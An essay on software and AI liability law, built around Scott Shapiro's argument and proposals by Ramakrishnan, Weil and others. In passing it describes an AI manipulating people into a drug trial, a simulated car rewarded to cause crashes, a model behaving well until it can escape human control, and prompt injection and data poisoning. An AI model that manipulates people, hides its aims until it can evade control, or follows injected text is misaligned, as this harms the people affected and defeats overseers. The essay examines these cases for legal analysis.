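Suppose a camera has a flaw with a 10 per cent chance of causing $50 million of harm to strangers, and the manufacturer could fix it for $1 million. The expected harm is $5 million. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent, so this manufacturer would be negligent if it skipped the fix.

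Whether the manufacturer pays for the fix depends on how much the victims could recover:

- If they recover half their losses, the manufacturer can expect to pay $2.5 million, so the $1 million fix saves it money.
- If they recover a tenth, it can expect to pay only $500,000, so it is cheaper to leave the flaw in place.

The manufacturer would break even on the fix if victims recovered one-fifth of their losses from it. Victims of a botnet would struggle to recover that much because they would have to trace the devices that attacked them. Suppose they could link 31.5 per cent of their losses to a manufacturer, which is the share of records in which the Mirai researchers could identify a device. If they won 60 per cent of those claims, they would recover about 19 per cent of their losses, and the manufacturer would still skip the fix.

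A fixed rule avoids this difficulty because a regulator can fine the manufacturer before any attack. This suits Mirai particularly well because its victims were not the manufacturers' customers, so they had no contract to rely on and could not have chosen a safer camera. But the fine has to be large enough and likely enough to deter manufacturers. A $10 million fine with a one-in-twenty chance of detection has an expected cost of $500,000, the same as the weak lawsuit.

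Fixed rules apply even where a precaution costs more than the harm it prevents. A rule requiring a $1 million fix would make the manufacturer pay for it even if it prevented only $200,000 of harm, whereas a court applying Hand's test would not. Rules therefore work best for cheap, well-understood measures such as unique passwords. Negligence law is better suited to complicated software, where the right precautions depend on what the program does.

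### Objections to software liability

Every large program has bugs, so courts need a way to decide when bugs should make a company liable. Musser summarises a scheme proposed by Jim Dempsey, a specialist in cybersecurity law. A company would be automatically liable if it used any of a list of especially bad practices, and protected if it followed secure development methods. In the remaining cases, courts would ask whether the product was defectively designed, as they do with cars or ladders.

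Some experts doubt that anyone can write such standards. Steven Lipner, who managed the VAX security project that DEC cancelled in 1990, points out that attempts to grade the security of software have failed repeatedly. His objection is stronger against the protection for good methods than against the list of bad ones, because a court can see that every copy of a program has the same password without grading the whole program. The standard of care can also rise over time. As AI makes it cheaper to find bugs and prove code safe, more omissions will count as careless under Hand's test.

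Musser objects to liability proposals' focus on security. In 2017 Russian-backed hackers slipped the NotPetya malware into the accounting software of a small Ukrainian company, Linkos Group. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike shut down computers around the world. Each incident caused losses of roughly $10 billion. Linkos could hardly have defended itself against such attackers, while CrowdStrike appears to have rushed out its update without proper testing. Yet most liability proposals would apply only to Linkos, because no hacker exploited CrowdStrike's bug. Musser adds that such a law would tempt companies to rush out patches that fix minor vulnerabilities but break their customers' systems.

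Shapiro would make developers liable for all kinds of harmful bugs, but only to people who have a contract with them or a relationship close to one. As in malpractice law, tort law would add to the contract instead of replacing it. This solves the problem of unlimited liability and treats CrowdStrike more sensibly. But the duty does little if a waiver can cancel it, and it gives nothing to people outside such a relationship, such as Dyn, which had no contract with the camera makers. A legislature could instead cap total damages, which would protect companies from ruin and still leave those people some compensation.

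Another worry is that liability would punish volunteers. Log4j, a free library for recording what a program does, had a vulnerability so serious that one US federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it, starting in 2021. If volunteers had to pay for losses on that scale, few would give code away. The usual answer is to put the duty on companies that build free code into products they sell. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2019, proposed making the final assembler of a product liable for known flaws it had left unpatched. Such a company earns money from the product and can test the code before using it.

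The last objection is that liability would slow innovation. Shapiro told IEEE Spectrum that Americans once held back from regulating cars for the same reason, until Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* persuaded them in the 1960s that cars were too dangerous, and "that's how we got seat belts". The comparison shows that an industry can survive safety rules, but it supports device rules better than liability, because federal rules required carmakers to put seat belts in new cars before selling them. It also doesn't show how much liability would cost small software companies, which are less able than Microsoft to afford lawyers and insurance.

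### What governments have done about liability

Shapiro welcomed the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, which called for a law making companies liable for insecure software. The law would stop companies with market power from using contracts to escape all liability, and would protect companies that followed secure methods. The strategy placed responsibility on sellers of commercial products rather than developers of open-source components. Congress had not passed such a law by November 2025, when Musser found that the Trump administration had not shown any particular interest in one. In June 2025, the administration had revoked much of a Biden order that set security requirements for federal contractors. Musser thought it would probably take another major attack on the government to test whether the administration might change its mind.

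The EU has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or separately. Liability is strict. A company can be liable for failing to supply a security update needed to keep the product safe, and it cannot use a contract to avoid liability. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer and, in some cases, an online marketplace. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

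The directive is much narrower in the harms it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work. Someone whose family photographs disappear because of a defective app could claim the cost of recovering them. Paris Hilton, whose photographs were leaked but not destroyed, would have had to show medically recognised psychological harm. Dyn could not have claimed, because it is a company and its losses were financial.

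## What the argument implies for governing AI developers

Shapiro does not appear to have proposed a liability rule for AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models. He has talked about AI mainly in connection with hacking, personal data and the work of lawyers, and he has helped build a tool for investigating automated decisions. His likely view of AI developers has to be inferred from his argument about software makers.

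### What Shapiro has said about AI

In 2023 he told Syed that AI matters to computer security in three ways: attackers use it, defenders use it, and attackers target it. His example of an attacker's tool was the "god bot", a chatbot that claims to relay the words of God or Jesus and could tell a believer to send someone cryptocurrency. Defenders had been using AI against intruders for more than a decade. Attackers can target a model by poisoning the data its developer trains it on, or by prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the model will read. Prompt injection resembles the attack on a website's name field, because the model receives instructions and the text it is processing as one stream.

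He also pointed out that personal data had become more valuable because it can train AI. In that context, he called liability the only thing that could change how companies treat data. He was talking about companies that let thieves take people's data, not about what a trained model might do.

Many engineers regard tools as morally neutral and leave it to users to use them well. In an interview that Slashdot excerpted, Shapiro called this attitude reasonable in a culture that teaches people how they ought to use the tools, but "very morally problematic" in one that does not. A new AI model can reach millions of people before any customs about its use have formed, so by this test its developer should not leave good use entirely to users. This moral judgment doesn't settle who should pay for harm.

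In his most recent comments, from an interview summarised in TalksOnLaw's *Law as Code* (2026), Shapiro warned that people could use AI to find weaknesses in legal codes, much as hackers find bugs in software. The course notes *Scott Shapiro Interview* give his main example, the clothing company J.Crew, which used the wording of its debt agreements to leave its creditors worse off without breaching them. AI could search for such loopholes in thousands of contracts and statutes. Shapiro thinks this is unavoidable, because a system that can work out how to comply with a rule can also work out how to get around it.

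Shapiro has a business interest in this subject, because his company translates rules on employee benefits into formal logic so that software can prove what follows from them. He does not think the method suits negligence, because no neat list of conditions settles what counts as reasonable care.

This contrast matters for any law on AI developers, although Shapiro does not apply it to them. A developer could use its own model to search a detailed safety rule for gaps. A duty to take reasonable care would have fewer gaps, since a court can condemn conduct that no legislator foresaw. But an honest developer would also find it harder to know in advance what the duty required.

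### Questioning a machine about a crash

TalksOnLaw quotes Shapiro as saying, "Once you automate a decision process, you change the structure of responsibility." A lawyer can ask a human driver why she entered a junction, but cannot cross-examine a self-driving car. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023), which Shapiro co-wrote, describes a tool called soid that comes close by letting an investigator ask what a program would have done in other circumstances.

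In their example, a self-driving car without right of way sees another car signalling a right turn and drives into the junction. The other car goes straight on and they collide. The self-driving car may have reasonably trusted the signal. It may have been impatient and ready to go whatever the signal was. Or it may have been looking for a chance to crash, as a fraudster might to claim insurance. The crash looks the same in each case, so the investigator asks two further questions:

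- Could a different signal have made the car wait?
- If the car had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn, would it have waited, to lure the other car into its path?

The reasonable car's answers are yes and no. The impatient car's are no and no, and the malicious car's are no and yes.

The tool finds the answers in three steps.

1. The investigator takes the car's log from the moment of the decision and changes some of the facts, for example by letting the other car's signal take any of its possible settings.
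2. The tool treats the changed facts as unknowns, as in algebra. It follows every path the program could take and turns those paths into a logical formula.
3. An automatic solver checks whether the car would act in a given way in all of these cases, or in at least one. If a single case settles the question, the tool shows it to the investigator, who can use it to choose the next question.

Judson and colleagues tested this on three simulated cars. They had trained the first with a heavy penalty for crashing, the second with rewards only for speed, and the third with rewards mainly for crashes. The tool distinguished the three, and each answer took between about four seconds and five minutes.

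The method needs the program itself and reliable logs, and it assumes that the program always responds to the same inputs in the same way. But a chatbot's output is usually partly random, and following every path through a model with billions of parameters would probably be impractical. So although the tool is good evidence of Shapiro's interest in accountability, it does not give courts a way to examine today's largest models.

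Shapiro also comes closest in this paper to stating a position on AI liability. He and his co-authors write that "with reward comes responsibility," and that whoever profits from deploying an automated system must bear the costs of its harms. They apply this to programmers, vendors, owners and even governments. They do not decide whether a model's developer or the business using it should pay, or whether the victim should have to prove carelessness.

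### From software makers to AI developers

Extending Shapiro's argument from software makers to AI developers takes three steps, and the extension is an inference, not a position he has stated:

1. Incentives shape how carefully a company builds and tests its models.
2. A developer does not bear all the harm that its models may cause.
3. The law should therefore make the developer bear more of that harm, or set duties that apply in advance.

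Recent lawsuits give some support to the first step. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), discusses the case of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allegedly after OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him. The complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly. The allegation remains unproven, but a race to launch first is the kind of pressure Shapiro has in mind.

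The second step is true, but developers don't capture all the benefits of their models either. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a colleague of Shapiro's at Yale Law School, gives the example of a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Criminals may use it to break into systems, while defenders use it to protect people who never pay the developer. If the developer had to pay for every crime and received nothing for the protection, it might withhold a model that did more good than harm. A court applying negligence can take the benefits into account. So to support the third step, the fact that some harm falls on strangers must be combined with an argument about which rule to choose.

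In some ways the case for liability is stronger for AI than for insecure software, because a model can cause harm with no attacker to blame. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes the lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense bond with a chatbot, died by suicide. A federal judge let the case proceed, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. A California law also stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

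Harm from AI may also be physical, and then the economic loss rule does not block a lawsuit. The rule still matters if, for example, an AI sales agent defrauds a customer. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts should require developers to take care not to release agents that commit acts that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an egregious malfunction, such as a chatbot urging a user to kill himself. This would help victims who cannot find an expert witness, since many outside experts depend on developers for access to their models.

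### Harm larger than the company

The comparison with ordinary software is weakest for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $100 billion. A developer worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that, so it expects to pay at most $5 billion. If a $20 billion precaution would remove the risk, taking it would on average leave society $80 billion better off but the developer at least $15 billion worse off.

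Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because a developer that a disaster would bankrupt loses nothing more if the disaster is larger. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better, since a developer that takes reasonable care may owe nothing. He imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of harm, and gives the cost and effect of three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from his figures.

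| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to society | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The developer's expected cost is the price of the programme plus its $5 billion multiplied by the chance of losing it. Society would do best with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one.

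Under negligence, the result depends on what the court counts as reasonable care. If the advanced programme is enough, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster, which is cheaper than the basic programme's $60 million. If the court requires the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it would go back to the basic one. Negligence therefore helps, but by Ramakrishnan's own figures it is too weak to secure the most valuable precautions. He accepts that the problem remains severe under either rule.

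The law professor Gabriel Weil instead proposes strict liability together with punitive damages for near misses in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. A court would make the responsible company pay for those injuries and also for the risk, revealed by the system's behaviour, of a much larger disaster.

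This works only if near misses are common enough. In the $10 trillion example, the harm is 20 times what the developer is worth. For the developer to expect to pay $100 billion, there would have to be about 20 near misses for every catastrophe, and each would have to cost it everything it owned. A court would also have to estimate the harm from a disaster that never happened. Weil acknowledges both difficulties. He adds that a model aware of its situation might behave well until it could escape human control, in which case there might be no near miss. If near misses seem likely to be rare, he would consider requiring official approval before release, as the United States does for drugs.

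In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* offered legislators a model law that would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Strict liability alone would have the same limit, because it cannot make a company pay more than it has.

### Precautions that nobody has invented

The makers of the cameras in the Mirai botnet neglected a precaution the computer industry already understood, but AI developers face some risks that nobody knows how to remove. In particular, they have no reliable method for making very capable models act as people intend. A court can make a developer pay for the resulting harm, but the developer would still lack a reliable way to prevent it.

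Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that strict liability works well when a company knows better than anyone else how to prevent harm, because the threat of paying damages makes it use that knowledge. If the company does not know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability can only deter it from going ahead with the activity.

Weil thinks society sometimes needs to deter developers from releasing a model. If current safeguards cannot make the model reasonably safe, its developer should wait for better ones. He doubts negligence law would make developers wait. He points out that after a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer had run the usual tests, not whether it should have released the model at all.

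Ramakrishnan replies that courts sometimes treat going ahead as negligent. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. His position is the stronger one when a developer knows that a serious danger remains. It is less clear what a court would do about a danger that experts dispute and that has not yet hurt anyone.

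Liability could also lead developers to spend more on safety research, but probably not enough, because their rivals would share the benefits of a new safety method. Weil therefore suggests prizes and public subsidies. Shapiro's preference for legal over technical remedies is least convincing here, because even if better rules delay a dangerous model, making it safe requires research.

### Judging the builders or the product

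Choi wants courts to examine the conduct of the people who design, train and test models. Because experts still disagree about good practice, he suggests judging developers by the customs of their profession, as courts do with doctors. A developer could follow any respected school of thought but would be liable for obviously unacceptable practices. But an entire profession may be too careless. If every developer skipped an expensive test, a victim could not easily show that skipping it broke with custom.

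Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should look for defects in the model instead, because outsiders can see little of how developers work. She thinks a developer's duties should continue after release. For example, if the maker of an image generator learned that people were retraining it to produce sexual images of children, it might have a duty to add safeguards or warnings.

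Negligence and products liability are similar in practice. Most American courts now decide whether a product's design is defective by weighing its risks against its benefits, which is much like asking whether the designer took reasonable care. The two approaches differ more in what they cover. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) notes that American courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product. Ramakrishnan argues that even if it is, products liability may not apply to a model that causes harm while its developer is using it internally, or after someone steals it. Negligence covers these cases, so it is the better general rule, though products liability could make it easier for people to sue over the chatbots they use.

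### Lawsuits and hidden risks

Sharkey and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether lawsuits reveal risks. Sharkey points to prescription drugs, where lawsuits have uncovered dangers that regulators missed and have encouraged manufacturers to keep monitoring their products. She argues that liability can help produce the information lawmakers need before they can write good safety rules for AI.

Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating dangers, because an investigation creates documents that a victim's lawyer can later use to show that the developer knew of the risk. Drug companies have a similar temptation, but regulators require them to test their products. He also fears that a developer facing a ruinous lawsuit might take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

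Both effects are plausible, but Ramakrishnan's concern matters more for catastrophes, since information that emerges in court afterwards comes too late. He considers making developers pay extra damages if they failed to look for the danger or to employ independent investigators, but doubts that this would be enough. He thinks the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do. This is advance regulation, and it fits Shapiro's argument as well as liability does, since Shapiro's best example of a successful rule is California's device law.

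### Doubts about new liability and new law

Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, is wary of lawsuits because he thinks freedom from them helped software drive American growth. Yet he thinks defending the present situation is the riskiest course for AI developers, since judges could extend liability to them without a new statute. As a compromise, he suggests protecting developers that follow agreed best practices. He is also drawn to a system in which AI agents negotiate contracts that settle in advance who pays for which harms. Such contracts could work well between a developer and its business customers, but they suit bystanders less well because bystanders have not agreed to them. Ball accepts that his system would probably not cover catastrophes by itself.

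Others doubt that AI needs special laws. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that people have repeatedly reacted to new technologies with fear and then with bad legislation. Lawmakers cannot predict how a technology will develop, large companies influence the rules, and outdated rules are hard to change. He would rely on long-standing general law, under which "fraud is still fraud" whatever tool the fraudster uses. This is a good argument against detailed rules that require today's technical methods, but not against tort law, which he counts among the general laws worth keeping. The argument is weakest for disasters that no later court case could remedy.

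Commentators also disagree about who should make the rules. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. AI Frontiers' essay argues that judges and state legislators lack the means to make liability consistent and fair. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) answers that a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI rules would leave a regulatory vacuum.

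### American practice in late 2026

The United States has adopted parts of several of these proposals. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety plans and report serious incidents. Both states impose these duties before any harm occurs, but they let developers write much of the safety plan themselves.

At the federal level, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump in September 2026. They agreed to use outside auditors, who could find dangers that a developer would rather not look for. Ramakrishnan wants auditors to do this, but he wants their powers to come from law, and a voluntary accord does not provide that.

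The government has also intervened more forcefully. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said it created no licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which put the company in much the same position as a developer that needs a licence. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

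Unlike a lawsuit, such a system can stop a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, and it works even if the harm could cost far more than the developer could pay. Its effect on how developers build models is harder to predict. Shapiro's argument depends on rules that change what companies do while they are still writing the code, and developers can plan for such rules only if they know in advance what officials will demand.
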